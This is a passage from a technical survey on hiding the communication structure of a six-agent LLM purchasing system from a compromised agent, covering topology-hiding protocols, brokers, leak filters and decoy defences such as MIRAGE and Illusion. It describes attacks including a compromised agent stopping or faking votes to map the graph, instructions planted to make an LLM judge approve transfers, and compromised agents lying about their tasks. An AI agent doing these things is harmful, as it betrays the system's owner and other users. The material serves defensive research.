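Here is a small example modulo 23 with *g* = 5. The Researcher's secret is 3, so its public key is 5^3 = 10. The Researcher encodes a vote of 0 as 1 and encrypts it with *r* = 2 as (8, 2). The Planner picks the secret 4, multiplies 8 by 2^4 and gets 13, so the ballot becomes (13, 2). On the way back, the Planner divides 13 by 2^4 and gets 8 again. The Researcher divides 8 by 2^3 and gets 1, which means nobody objected.

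In this example, the second number stays at 2, which would let agents recognise the ballot. In the real protocol, each agent also re-randomises the ballot, which changes both numbers but not the vote. The real protocol also uses primes with hundreds of digits.

### Why the ballots do not reveal the graph

In each round, the Negotiator receives one ballot and one key from each of its two neighbours, and sends one ballot and one key to each. This pattern is the same on every graph in which the Negotiator has two neighbours. The keys don't reveal the graph's structure either, because the product of any key and a new random key looks like a new random key. The Negotiator therefore can't tell whether a ballot has just entered the network or has already passed through every other agent.

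The simulator in Akavia and colleagues' proof is correspondingly simple. It gives the Negotiator zeros encrypted under new keys on the way out and encryptions of the final result on the way back. It needs only the result and the number of neighbours the Negotiator has.

A single ballot wandering through the network would reveal more, because the time between its visits to the Negotiator would depend on the graph. Several independent ballots would also leak information, because if two of them reached the Negotiator from Legal in the same round, the Negotiator could infer that Legal has at least two neighbours. The random matching of ballots to links sends exactly one ballot in each direction on each link.

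Agents can tell their own links apart without knowing their neighbours' names, so Akavia and colleagues give each link a random label that only the agents at its two ends know. Under Moran and colleagues' definition, each agent learns its neighbours' identities, so two compromised agents can check whether they share a neighbour. With random labels, an attacker who controls the Researcher and the Negotiator might see link 31 at the Researcher and links 8 and 20 at the Negotiator, but can't tell from the protocol that 31 and 8 both lead to the Planner. If the Planner also writes ordinary instructions to both agents, those instructions could easily reveal the shared connection.

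### How long the ballots have to travel

Each ballot takes a random walk through the graph, and a short walk can miss an agent. The shortest route from the Researcher to the Auditor has four links, but a ballot that has just moved from the Researcher to the Planner has a 1 in 18 chance of following the rest of that route. On average, a walk from the Researcher takes about 24 steps to reach the Auditor.

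A walk that misses a vote can also reveal something about the graph. If the Auditor objects but the Negotiator's ballot comes back without an objection, an attacker who learns of the objection elsewhere can infer that the objector is probably far away. The walks therefore have to be long enough to visit every agent on any possible graph. The agents can't choose the length to suit the real graph, because the length would then reveal something about it.

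Akavia and colleagues start from a known result about random walks. On a connected graph with *n* agents and *m* links, a walk needs at most 4*nm* steps on average to visit everyone, which is less than 4*n*³. If an average is at most 4*n*³, at least half of all walks finish within twice that, 8*n*³ steps. Repeating such a walk κ times reduces the chance of missing someone to at most 2^(−κ). This gives

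*T* = 8κ*n*³

and the complete vote, out and back, takes

2*T* = 16κ*n*³ rounds

For six agents, that is 3,456κ rounds. The right κ depends on how much risk the owner accepts:

| | κ = 40 | κ = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| chance that a given ballot misses someone | less than 1 in a trillion | practically zero |
| rounds | 138,240 | 442,368 |
| messages, with 12 per round | about 1.7 million | about 5.3 million |
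| time at 1 millisecond per round | 2.3 minutes | 7.4 minutes |
| time at 50 milliseconds per round | 1.9 hours | 6.1 hours |

The times assume that each agent does its calculations within the round. A ballot and its key consist of three large numbers of 256 bytes each. With κ = 40, the agents would send about 1.3 gigabytes to answer one yes-or-no question.

The bound on the walk is much higher than six agents need. A walk on a chain of six visits everyone in 31 steps on average, even from the worst starting point, while the bound of 4*n*³ is 864. Six agents have at most 15 links, so the agents could use 4*nm* instead, which is 360, and the vote would take 57,600 rounds. Calculating the exact worst case for six agents would probably shorten the vote much further.

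The number of rounds rises quickly with the number of agents. With κ = 40, a vote among 20 agents takes 5.1 million rounds. The agents also need to know an upper limit on their number, so they learn something about the system. The owner could hide the real number by setting the limit at 12 instead of 6, but the vote would take eight times as long.

Some graphs allow much shorter walks. On expanders, which are well-connected graphs with relatively few links, the number of steps grows roughly as *n* log *n*. But the agents can use the shorter walk only if the owner reveals that the graph is an expander.

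Akavia and colleagues also describe a version that replaces random walks with a fixed sequence of turns, which guarantees that each ballot visits every agent. Each agent numbers its links. To forward a ballot, it starts at the link the ballot arrived on and counts forward by the next term in the sequence. However, the researchers know of no useful upper bound on the length of the sequences that agents can efficiently calculate themselves.

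### Facts that need cryptography to hide

Other researchers have asked which facts about a graph agents could hide without relying on unproven cryptographic assumptions. Where that is impossible, the protocol needs key agreement or oblivious transfer. Key agreement lets two parties who share no secret create one over a line that others can read, as browsers do when they open an HTTPS connection. Oblivious transfer lets a receiver obtain one of a sender's two messages without learning the other, while the sender doesn't learn which one the receiver chose. Oblivious transfer requires a stronger assumption than key agreement.

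The simple broadcast uses no cryptography at all. Ball and colleagues, in their work on minimal assumptions, work out exactly what it reveals to an agent: how far each of its neighbours is from the broadcaster. If the agents already know these distances, the simple broadcast keeps everything else about the graph secret. Hiding the distances is harder, even from one semi-honest agent:

| What the protocol hides | Compromised agents | What it needs at least |
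|---|---|---|
| nothing about the neighbours' distances | 1 | no assumption |
| the direction of the broadcaster | 1 | key agreement |
| the distance to the broadcaster, when the direction is known | 1 | a weak form of key agreement, if the number of rounds is constant |
| whether an agent's two neighbours have a link to each other | 1 | key agreement |
| who is broadcasting, and whether there are two or three agents | 1 | a weak form of oblivious transfer |
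| whether a ring of four agents is missing a link | 2 | oblivious transfer |

The fourth row is the Negotiator's question about the Planner and Legal. The last row comes from *Exploring the Boundaries of Topology-Hiding Computation*, by Ball, Boyle and colleagues.

The proof about hiding the broadcaster's direction shows why such results hold. Suppose four agents form a chain, and a protocol prevents one of the middle agents from learning whether the broadcaster is to its left or right. Alice and Bob can use this protocol to create a shared secret over a public line. They simulate the chain from opposite ends, sending everything the middle agent would see over the line. Each secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to play the broadcaster at their own end.

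If Alice and Bob both chose to broadcast, or neither did, they notice and try again. If only one did, both know from their own coin toss which end the broadcaster is at. An eavesdropper sees only what the middle agent sees, so it can't tell which end. The broadcaster's side, left or right, is now a secret bit that Alice and Bob share. Any protocol that hides the direction can therefore produce a secret key, so no such protocol can exist if key agreement is impossible.

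Ball and colleagues also study one compromised agent among a known number of agents, at least three. They show that if every possible graph stays connected after losing any one agent, the agents can compute any function without a cryptographic assumption. Otherwise, key agreement is necessary and sufficient.

The purchasing system needs key agreement because removing Legal cuts off Payment and the Auditor. Adding a link between the Researcher and the Auditor would fix this. The attacker would then necessarily know in advance that the graph stays connected without any one agent, but this would not narrow down the graph much, since 11,368 graphs on six named agents have that property. But the protocol needs more resources as the number of possible graphs grows, so it suits only small systems.

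When several agents are compromised, far fewer graphs allow protection without computational assumptions. In *Information-Theoretic Topology-Hiding Broadcast*, Banoun, Boyle and Cohen (2024) found one family of graphs that does, in which triangles of agents all share one central agent, like an orchestrator whose workers talk in pairs. A broadcast in these graphs can hide who works with whom from any number of semi-honest agents.

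The central agent would reveal its position if it simply delivered the message to everyone. In the version for two triangles, which Banoun and colleagues build on, the central agent instead splits the message for each recipient into two random shares. It delivers one itself and sends the other through the recipient's remaining neighbour. Other agents send out shares of zero, which don't change the message but make each of them look as if it could be the centre.

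What the agents already know about the graph also affects what they can hide. In a wheel, a central agent is linked to every agent on a ring. A star has no ring, so its outer agents are linked only to the center. Banoun and colleagues show that a broadcast can hide the arrangement of the agents without cryptographic assumptions if the possible graphs are all wheels or all stars. If the graph could be either a wheel or a star with the same number of agents, the broadcast needs key agreement.

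*Topology-Hiding Computation From Key Agreement in Diameter-Two Graphs* (Banoun, Boyle and Cohen, 2026) examines whether protection against several compromised agents always requires oblivious transfer. It considers graphs in which any two agents are at most two links apart. For various classes of these graphs, key agreement is enough. In some of them, it protects a broadcast unless every agent is compromised, and a general computation if fewer than half are.

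They also found classes of graphs in which hiding a broadcast from one compromised agent requires no assumption but hiding it from two requires key agreement. A system whose orchestrator has a link to every agent has this short diameter, but the purchasing system doesn't because the Researcher and the Auditor are four links apart.

These results matter more for theory than for an owner who already uses encrypted connections, since those connections depend on key agreement anyway. The number of rounds and the possibility of an active attacker are bigger problems for such an owner.

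### Stopping an agent to learn about the graph

The random-walk protocol is secure only if the compromised agents follow it. An attacker who controls the Auditor as well as the Negotiator can make the Auditor stop sending. In the next round, Payment has one ballot too few to pass on. Unless the agents hide the missing ballot, the gap moves through the network as a ballot would.

In the real graph, the Negotiator can notice the first missing ballot two rounds after Payment does. If the Auditor were attached to Legal instead, the Negotiator could notice it one round after Legal did. Lavigne, Liu-Zhang and colleagues warn in *Topology-Hiding Computation Beyond Semi-Honest Adversaries* that attackers who see which walks fail on which links can get a good idea of where the agent stopped.

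An attacker can also learn about the graph by sending false votes while staying in the protocol. Suppose that everyone else votes 0 and the Auditor breaks the rules by voting 1 only in the second round. If the Negotiator's ballot comes back with a 1, it must have reached the Auditor on its second step. That can't happen in the real graph, where the Negotiator and the Auditor are three links apart. If the Auditor were attached to Legal, it would happen to a quarter of the ballots that the Negotiator sends to Legal.

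Moran and colleagues prove that no protocol can completely hide every graph from an attacker who can stop agents. Their proof uses a chain with the broadcaster at the left end. If an agent in the middle stops in the first round, the agents to its right never receive the broadcaster's bit and can only guess it. If it stops in the last round, the protocol ends before distant agents can find out, so they output the correct bit. At some point between these two rounds, stopping one round later must therefore change how often the agents are correct.

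The attacker stops one agent in that round and another, further to the right, one round later. An agent to the left of both is affected only by the earlier stop, and an agent to the right of both only by the later one. A compromised agent's output therefore gives a hint about which side of the stopped agents it is on.

The hint can be weak. The probability of a correct output has to rise from about one half to 1 over the whole protocol, so in a protocol with 100 rounds, some one-round delay changes that probability by at least about half a percentage point. More rounds allow a smaller leak. Ball and colleagues prove in *Exploring the Boundaries* that a protocol for *n* agents that leaks at most δ bits needs a number of rounds at least proportional to *n*/δ.

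### Protocols that limit the leak

Moran and colleagues have a protocol that lets agents stop without revealing anything, as long as the attacker doesn't control a whole neighbourhood and the remaining agents stay connected. If there are six agents, they run the broadcast 11 times and reveal the outputs only at the end. At most five agents can stop, and each can spoil only one run, so most of the outputs are correct.

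This would protect the purchasing system from an attacker who controls only the Negotiator, because the Planner and Legal have their own link. It would not help if the attacker controlled Legal, because removing Legal splits the system in two. The owner usually can't predict which agent an attacker will compromise.

Lavigne and colleagues limit what an attacker can learn by stopping an agent, on any graph. Their protocol runs in phases, one for each agent. In each phase, only one ballot carries real information, and the others are dummies that always return a 1. An agent that notices that a neighbour has stopped spoils all the ballots it handles in later phases, which makes the vote fail. The attacker therefore gets one useful chance to stop an agent, and learns at most whether this interrupted the real ballot, which is one bit.

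Each ballot carries many copies of the vote, all but one of them dummies, to reduce the leak further. The agents shuffle the copies as they pass the ballot along, and the last holder picks one. With 100 copies, an attacker who interrupts the ballot learns the bit only 1% of the time. The agents must repeat the phase thousands of times to make sure they get the result themselves.

Ball and colleagues need far fewer rounds because they give every agent a secure hardware box, which runs a fixed program with a secret key that the agent cannot read. Each agent has a threshold round. If it learns of a stop before that round, it reports a failure at the end, and otherwise it reports the result. The thresholds are far enough apart that news of a stop can arrive close to only one of them, so the attacker again learns at most one bit. To reduce the leak further, the boxes hide each threshold among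 many possible rounds.

| Protocol | Largest leak | Growth in rounds | Six agents, κ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavigne and colleagues | 1 bit | *n*⁴(log *n* + κ) | about 880,000 rounds |
| Lavigne and colleagues, with dummy copies | a fraction *p* of a bit | *n*⁴(log *n* + κ)²/*p* | about 3.8 billion rounds for *p* = 0.01 |
| Ball and colleagues, with secure hardware | 1 bit | *n*² | depends on a constant factor |
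| Ball and colleagues, with hidden thresholds | a fraction δ of a bit | *n*³/δ | depends on a constant factor |

At one millisecond per round, 3.8 billion rounds would take about 43 days. Secure hardware makes the protocol much more practical, but every agent's box contains the same secret program. An attacker who extracted the key from one box could probably read the encrypted information all the boxes exchange.

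Leaks of one bit could add up over many votes, because the Negotiator needs only ten bits to identify one graph among 1,024. Lavigne and colleagues prevent this by recording that an agent has stopped, which makes every later vote fail too. An attacker can therefore end all voting by stopping one agent. If the owner restarts the system and clears the record, the attacker gets another chance to learn a bit.

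Lavigne and colleagues also deal with an attacker who chooses the compromised agents' random numbers. The agents first combine random values from their neighbours, so no agent has to rely on its own. Lavigne and colleagues still assume that the agents follow the other rules. In 2018, Ball and colleagues described security against agents that break the rules arbitrarily as an open problem that no earlier work had addressed.

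### Votes, sums and free text from AI agents

These papers are theoretical work on abstract parties, and none tests its protocol with AI agents. A designer could still use such a protocol with AI agents, as with P-DPOP+, by letting each agent's language model choose a vote and an ordinary program handle the ballots. If the attacker controls only what the model writes, for example through instructions planted in a document, the program will keep following the protocol. An attacker who has taken over the whole machine can also change the program.

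The agents can use the random-walk protocol directly to veto a supplier, but other short questions need a general secure computation on top of it. To add up spending as in the earlier example, the agents would publish their keys, send the random parts and announce the sums. Each of these steps needs a broadcast, so with κ = 40 the computation takes about 415,000 rounds, or seven minutes at a millisecond per round. The agents could choose a supplier in a similar way, by giving each candidate a score and revealing only the winner.

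The result may reveal more than the owner intends. The Negotiator learns from a count of five objections that the system has at least five agents, but learns from a veto only that somebody objected. If every agent publishes a key, the others can also work out the number of agents by counting keys, unless the owner adds fake ones.

Lavigne and colleagues propose avoiding repeated broadcasts by passing a ballot from agent to agent. The ballot collects each agent's encrypted input, and the last holder computes the result without decrypting anything. This takes about as many rounds as one of their broadcasts. However, it needs an unusually compact form of fully homomorphic encryption. They obtain this from indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of making programs unreadable that is still far from practical.

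Running a language model inside the secure computation would take far more time or data than a vote. A model with 32 layers has to process them in order for every token. Even with only one broadcast per layer, when many would normally be needed, one token would take 4.4 million rounds. At a millisecond per round, that is about 74 minutes per token, or five days for an answer of 100 tokens. Some secure computations need only a few rounds in total, but they send much more data in each. At about 1.3 gigabytes per broadcast bit, sending just one bit for each parameter of an 8-billion-parameter model would take roughly 10 billion gigabytes.

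A company that owns all six agents can usually do something simpler, such as running a small vote-counting program on a server that none of the agents controls. The agents send their votes to the server and get back the result, which takes two rounds instead of 138,240. The server would serve as the perfectly trustworthy helper in the simulation definition. Topology-hiding computation is more useful when several organisations share a system and none of them trusts another to know the whole graph.

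Even then, it hides the graph only from the participants. The ballots use every link in every round, so anyone who records the network traffic can still see the whole graph. The protocol also doesn't cover the agents' ordinary messages. If Legal tells the Negotiator that the Auditor has objected, the secret vote no longer hides that objection.

Like Legal's earlier remark about "our auditor", a free-text result can reveal its sources without breaking the protocol's guarantee. The owner can restrict the result to "objection" or "no objection", but then the Negotiator doesn't learn what to change in the contract.

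## Restricting and disguising what agents are shown

The trusted server that could count the agents' votes can also relay their everyday messages. It can remove names, standardise wording and withhold facts, so the Negotiator gets fewer clues about the rest of the system. An owner can also plant false clues that lead an attacker to infer the wrong graph.

### A broker that hides who is writing

Programmers call a server that passes messages between other programs a broker. Each purchasing agent would connect only to the broker, which knows the six permitted links and uses different names on each one. For the three agents in the ring, the names might be:

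| Agent | Name the Planner sees | Name the Negotiator sees | Name Legal sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | – | K7 | R2 |
| Negotiator | D4 | – | M9 |
| Legal | T1 | B3 | – |

When the Negotiator writes to B3, the broker looks up the name, delivers the message to Legal and lists the sender as M9. It also checks that the sender is allowed to use this link, and labels the message as an order, a draft or an approval. The Negotiator can do its job without being told that B3 is Legal.

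Separate names keep a compromised Researcher and a compromised Negotiator from comparing pseudonyms and discovering that they share a neighbour, as random link labels do in topology-hiding computation. They also hide an agent's identity when another agent mentions it. If Legal tells the Negotiator that "R2 has changed the deadline", the Negotiator can't tell whether R2 is K7 or an agent it has never heard of. P-DPOP+ uses several codenames for the same reason.

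Even when the senders' names are hidden, a classifier like WebWeaver's can still recognise the senders by their writing, so the broker also has to change the text.

### Fixed formats and neutral wording

The safest text is a form that allows only a fixed set of answers. Suppose Legal may answer a draft only with "approve", "reject" or "revise clause *n*", where *n* is between 1 and 20. With 22 possible answers, each answer carries at most log₂ 22 ≈ 4.5 bits of information. Picking one graph out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, so a single answer can't identify the graph, although three could in principle. In practice, three answers would reveal far less than this maximum, because Legal isn't trying to describe the graph.

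A form removes personal style completely, but the type of form still suggests the sender's job. For example, an agent that sends price limits probably does the planning. Forms also can't express a new contract clause, so some messages have to stay in free text.

For those, the broker could have a language model rewrite every message in the same neutral style. This has the same limits as the paraphrasing that Dietrich recommends. The subject matter may still identify the sender, and rewriting may change the meaning, for example by turning "within 30 days" into "in about a month".

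*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) used a rewriting model to remove sensitive facts from agents' messages, and its results show how this can fail. In a small development sample, 27 of 35 rewrites passed another model's check on the first attempt. The other eight each failed three times, so the system deleted the fact instead. An early version of the prompt made the model repeat the name of the field it was supposed to hide. Replacing "pending harassment lawsuit" with "pending legal matter" still counted as a disclosure. In the full experiment, some rewrites contained the original value word for word until the researchers added a simple text comparison.

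The broker would have to remove both facts and style, which are different tasks. Legal's remark about "our auditor" would still reveal that the Auditor exists even if the broker reworded it neutrally.

### Rules about who may learn what

To remove such remarks, the broker needs rules about which facts each agent may receive. These rules can be based on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the subject, the type of information, the sender, the recipient, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, it may be appropriate for the Planner to know a company's bank balance, but not for the Negotiator.

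Checking each message separately misses some leaks. The Negotiator might be barred from seeing the balance but still work it out from last month's balance in one message and this month's change in another. Or the Planner might be allowed to receive the balance and then pass it on to the Negotiator.

Wu, Delattre and Cao (2026), in *Judging Before Propagation*, address both problems with a task graph, which records each agent's current job and who is supposed to pass work to whom. (They are not the team behind the Communication Inference Attack.) When an agent requests a fact from the shared memory, a trusted controller looks ahead at all the places the fact could go. A language model judges each transfer, taking into account what the recipient has already received. For a set of transfers *P*, the rule is

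allowed(*P*) = allowed(transfer 1) AND allowed(transfer 2) AND …

The controller can apply this rule in two ways. In Full-Scope mode, *P* includes every transfer further down the task graph. If the Planner requests the bank balance and its work will later reach the Negotiator, which isn't allowed to see the balance, the Planner doesn't get the balance either. In Auto-Region mode, the Planner gets the balance, and a filter removes it from the Planner's messages to the Negotiator.

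The filter splits a message into separate claims and looks for the protected value. It then uses two small language models to find claims with the same meaning. If it can't remove those claims safely, it blocks the whole message. It also blocks any message sent along a link that isn't in the task graph.

### Results on MAPLE-Bench

Wu, Delattre and Cao built MAPLE-Bench, a benchmark of 144 cases, to test the method. It has 36 cases each in healthcare, finance, human resources and everyday life. Each case has four working agents in a chain, a tree or a branching graph. One agent is compromised in 108 of the cases, and two are compromised in the other 36. The memory contains 30 invented facts, and the agents need seven of them to answer five multiple-choice questions.

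In the main test, the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the judge on GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Protection | Unauthorised disclosures per case | Different forbidden facts seen by compromised agents | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15.84 | 2.90 | 81.0% |
| check each release from memory, using the recipient's history | 10.47 | 1.58 | 83.3% |
| check every transfer as it happens | 6.11 | 0.99 | 80.7% |
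| Auto-Region | 1.49 | 0.35 | 80.0% |
| Full-Scope | 0.62 | 0.16 | 77.9% |

Looking ahead prevents many disclosures that local checks miss. It reduced accuracy only slightly in this test, but that result depends on the judge. When Haiku also served as the judge, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 68.4% in Auto-Region mode and to 62.2% in Full-Scope mode. The judge also used about 133,000 tokens per case in Auto-Region mode and 145,000 in Full-Scope mode, which is a lot for five questions.

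These compromised agents may request more than they need, lie about their tasks and reword what they pass on, which fits the Negotiator well. Wu, Delattre and Cao exclude channels outside the system and secret codes in permitted messages.

### What content rules do for structure

All the protected facts in MAPLE-Bench are ordinary content, such as a patient's availability for an appointment. An owner could also protect facts about the agents, such as that Payment reports to an Auditor. The filter would then have a good chance of catching a message that states this openly. It would not catch clues from writing style, delays or the mere arrival of a message, because none of these is a claim in the text.

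Full-Scope mode can even reveal structure. Suppose the Negotiator and Legal may see a rival supplier's bid, but Payment may not. If the Negotiator's work eventually goes to Payment, the controller refuses the Negotiator's request for the bid. If it doesn't, the controller releases the bid. An attacker who knows the permissions can therefore learn from a refusal that a forbidden recipient is probably further down the graph. (The refusal could also have another cause, such as what an agent has received before.)

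The Negotiator could thus get different answers from two graphs that differ only in what happens after Legal, which Moran and colleagues' game forbids. In Auto-Region mode, this leak is much smaller because the answer depends on the Negotiator's own permissions and the facts already cleared for it. Full-Scope mode protects content better but may protect the graph worse, and Wu, Delattre and Cao measured only how well the modes protect content.

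### Cleaning messages for each recipient

Ogundoyin and Ikram's system, RECONS, looks for sensitive values in a message, decides which ones the recipient may have, and replaces or removes the rest. It replaces a name with a pseudonym and an account number with another number in the same format, and it rewrites sensitive prose.

A given key always turns the same name into the same pseudonym. This keeps records consistent, but if it were used to hide agents, it would bring back the problem of shared pseudonyms. To avoid this, the owner would need a separate key for each link.

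The team used 485 scenarios from the AgentLeak benchmark, kept 80 for development and tested RECONS on the other 405:

| Method | Unauthorised disclosures that remained | Authorised disclosures that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, an open-source privacy filter | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| delete everything the detector finds | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |
| RECONS, but with the same permissions for every recipient | 29.81% | 100% |

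Without a filter, 96.7% of the unauthorised disclosures got through. The published table gives 0% for authorised disclosures without a filter, which must be an error, since nothing had removed them.

The last row matters most for judging the idea. RECONS keeps far more permitted information than blanket deletion, but so does a simple list of permitted facts that ignores the recipient. Adjusting the rules to the recipient lowered leakage by only about half a percentage point. The test provides little evidence about this difference, because it contains only 303 authorised disclosures, and only 10 of the 405 scenarios have any information that an agent may legitimately share.

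The detector is the main weakness, because it failed to flag 95.5% of the unauthorised disclosures that remained. It did worst on facts that are sensitive because of their meaning, such as a legal strategy, and 55.7% of these still got through. RECONS would probably be weakest on remarks that reveal structure, since a remark like "Our auditor wants a second quote" is also sensitive because of its meaning and contains no number or fixed pattern to search for. Its threat model also assumes that the recipient only reads what arrives, whereas the Negotiator could ask questions designed to produce answers the detector misses.

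The same experiments suggest that the arrival of a fact can reveal how far it has travelled. The team compared two frameworks using hierarchies of seven agents, and checked whether a protected value reached any of the agents they had added to the original pair:

| Distance from the agent that first had the value | AutoGen | LangGraph |
|---|---|---|
| at least one added agent is a direct neighbour | 34.0% | 55.9% |
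| every added agent is at least two links away | 2.8% | 60.3% |

In AutoGen, where agents pass values on in messages, the value was about 12 times as likely to arrive when it had only one link to cross. In LangGraph, where agents share state, distance made little difference. If the purchasing system behaved like AutoGen, an unexpected fact in the Negotiator's inbox would suggest a nearby source, and a filter that removed the fact would also remove this clue.

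### The broker as a target

A broker that hides the graph from six agents has to know the graph and hold the table of pseudonyms. If it filters or rewrites messages, it also has the text of every message. The controller in *Judging Before Propagation* also records what each agent has received. An attacker who takes over the broker gets all of this, which is much worse than controlling the Negotiator.

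Using a language model as the judge inside the broker makes this easier, because the model reads text that the Negotiator wrote. The Negotiator could include instructions for the judge, such as a demand to approve the transfer. Wu, Delattre and Cao tell their judge not to follow instructions that appear in the data. Similar warnings weakened the MASLeak attack but didn't stop it.

The owner can reduce the risk by using an ordinary program to deliver messages, since it doesn't follow instructions contained in their text. The owner can also split the work between two servers, one that delivers encrypted messages it can't read, and another that rewrites the text without being given the identity of the sending or receiving machine. Oblivious HTTP divides roles in a similar way, and both arrangements fail if the two servers share their records.

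With a broker, a network observer sees only messages going to or from the broker, so addresses alone no longer show that Legal writes to Payment. Message timing can still reveal this, unless the broker delays messages or adds cover traffic.

### MIRAGE: a decoy graph for outside users

Instead of withholding evidence, an owner can supply evidence of a graph that doesn't exist. MIRAGE, which *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* introduced in September 2026, does this against outside users. (It has nothing to do with Yan and Zhang's cache defence, *Mirage*.)

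It starts by choosing a decoy graph with the same agents in the same order as the real system. The decoy's links run only from earlier agents to later ones, and every agent must have a route to the last agent, which writes the answer.

Suppose the purchasing agents work in one direction only, in the order Researcher, Planner, Negotiator, Legal, Payment, Auditor. MIRAGE could choose this decoy:

| Links | In the real graph | In the decoy |
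|---|---|---|
| Researcher → Planner, Negotiator → Legal, Payment → Auditor | yes | yes |
| Planner → Negotiator, Planner → Legal, Legal → Payment | yes | no |
| Researcher → Negotiator, Planner → Payment, Legal → Auditor | no | yes |

The difference between the two graphs is

ρ = 1 − (links in both graphs) / (links in either graph) = 1 − 3/9 ≈ 0.67

where 0 means identical graphs and 1 means no links in common. The owner sets a minimum for ρ. An attacker who recovered this decoy perfectly would be right about three of six links, for an F1 of 0.50.

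The rules allow 31 × 15 × 7 × 3 × 1 = 9,765 graphs for these six agents, because each agent except the last needs at least one link to a later agent. Payment has only one later agent, so Payment → Auditor appears in all 9,765. MIRAGE can't hide this link, or the link between the last two agents in any system that meets these rules. ρ therefore can't reach 1, although 1 is among the minimum values listed for the experiments.

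Next, MIRAGE makes the text fit the decoy. For each false link, a language model writes a passage that makes the later agent seem to have used the earlier one's work. Payment's visible text might pick up a point about delivery dates from the Planner. For real links that the decoy leaves out, MIRAGE writes several paraphrases of the later agent's text and picks the one with the lowest value of

distortion + λ × similarity to the hidden senders' texts

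For example, one paraphrase of Legal's text might have a distortion of 0.10 and a similarity of 0.70 to the Planner's text, while another has a distortion of 0.25 and a similarity of 0.30. With λ = 0.5, their totals are 0.45 and 0.40, so MIRAGE picks the second. With λ = 0.1, it picks the first, which is closer to what Legal wrote.

Finally, MIRAGE keeps two versions of the run. The agents work with the real messages over the real graph, while the altered texts shape the answer the user sees.

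### How well MIRAGE worked

The tests used one attack, the Communication Inference Attack by Wu and colleagues, on systems from the same three design methods and four sets of tasks as in the attack's own experiments. There, its average AUC was 0.87. These are the averages over the four sets for systems designed by G-Designer:

| Defence | AUC | Pairs classified correctly | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| warning the agents about hidden instructions | 0.78 | 67% | 0.64 |
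| marking the input as data | 0.76 | 68% | 0.65 |
| MIRAGE | 0.66 | 48% | 0.46 |

MIRAGE weakened the attack considerably more than the two simpler defences, but an AUC of 0.66 is still above chance, so some of the real signal remained. The attack did better when either the false links or the paraphrases were missing, so both contributed to the defence.

The attack's low F1 under MIRAGE looks less reassuring because the blind guess described earlier scores higher. That guess needs only the order of the agents, which MIRAGE leaves visible. On G-Designer's seven-agent systems for general knowledge, it scores about 0.60, against 0.49 for the attack under MIRAGE. On five-agent systems as dense as those in the attack's own mathematics tests, it scores about 0.90, against 0.42. MIRAGE misleads an attacker who trusts the texts, but one who suspects a decoy can do better by ignoring them and guessing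 from the order.

The main results show the loss of task accuracy, described as minor, only in charts. They give no figure for the extra computation, which the procedure suggests could be substantial. With three false links and five paraphrases per agent (using more than about five stopped helping), the purchasing system would generate 33 extra texts for every six real ones.

### Illusion: fake messages on fake links

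Cheung and colleagues object that MIRAGE works only if the attacker never sees the real messages. If the messages leak through an agent's memory or a successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its rules), the altered version no longer helps. Their own defence, Illusion, assumes that the attacker has every message and knows the order. It leaves the real messages unchanged and adds fake ones between agents that have no link.

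Before deployment, a language model writes templates for possible fake links. Each template instructs the sending agent to write a message in its usual style and format without adding new information about the task. For example, on a fake link to Legal, the Researcher might reword its supplier review.

Illusion then tests how much each fake message changes the receiver's reply and gives priority to those that change it least. It adds the fake links one at a time, up to three by default. It reruns the whole system after each one and stops if the answers have changed too much.

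A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so for the final evaluation the team ran each task ten times with the fake links and ten times without. They checked whether answers differed more between the two groups than within the group without fake links. They also tested whether task accuracy had fallen by more than five percentage points.

Real links always remain visible in the messages. In the one-way purchasing system, which has six real links and three fake ones, an attacker who reported all nine as real would have a recall of 1, a precision of 6/9 and an F1 of 0.80. If the attacker also knew that exactly three were fake, there would be 84 ways to choose them, far fewer than the 9,765 graphs that MIRAGE's rules allow.

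### How well Illusion worked

Cheung and colleagues tested chains, trees and stars, with Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen 3.5 9B as the agents' model, on general knowledge, school mathematics and graduate-level science. They gave the Communication Inference Attack its best-case performance and also had GPT-5.4 infer the links:

| Attack | F1 before | F1 with Illusion | Graph similarity before | Graph similarity with Illusion |
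|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication Inference Attack | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The first three fake links used about 1,000 extra tokens and reduced the attack's F1 by 30%. Adding three more used about another 1,000 tokens and reduced it by a further 16%. The defence also worked in MetaGPT, a system in which four agents write software together. The share of programs that passed their tests there fell only from 73.4% to 73.3%.

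The answers passed the similarity test in all 18 combinations of model, shape and dataset, and accuracy passed in 16. The exceptions were both models with the star shape on the science questions, where accuracy fell by about two points and the results do not rule out a larger loss.

Llama's accuracy in chains rose from 60.0% to 63.5% on general knowledge and from 82.1% to 86.5% on mathematics. These gains are larger than chance would easily explain, so the fake messages do affect the agents. A restatement can still give new information to a receiver that never saw the original.

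If the Negotiator is compromised, a fake message from the Researcher would give it some of the Researcher's real findings, which a recipient rule might forbid it from seeing. The message would also reveal that the Researcher exists, so Illusion can break agent privacy in order to hide the graph.

### Would either fool the Negotiator?

The disagreement between the two defences comes down to where the attacker looks:

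| | MIRAGE | Illusion |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker has | the final answers | the final answers and the messages between agents |
| Real messages | stay as they are inside the system, altered in what users see | stay as they are everywhere |
| Real links | can disappear from view | remain among the fake ones |
| Tested against an agent inside the system | no | no |

MIRAGE would do nothing against the compromised Negotiator while it works, because the agents, including the Negotiator, exchange real messages. When the Negotiator asks Legal for messages that Legal has received, as in the active attack by Xiong and colleagues, it gets real ones. The owner could give the agents the altered versions instead, but they would then be working from distorted information, which MIRAGE avoids by keeping two versions.

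Illusion is more likely to work because its fake messages travel inside the system. If Legal hands over its inbox, the Negotiator finds a fake message from the Researcher in it. A classifier that correctly recognises the Researcher's style would add a link that doesn't exist, and the graph-completion model would treat that link as known.

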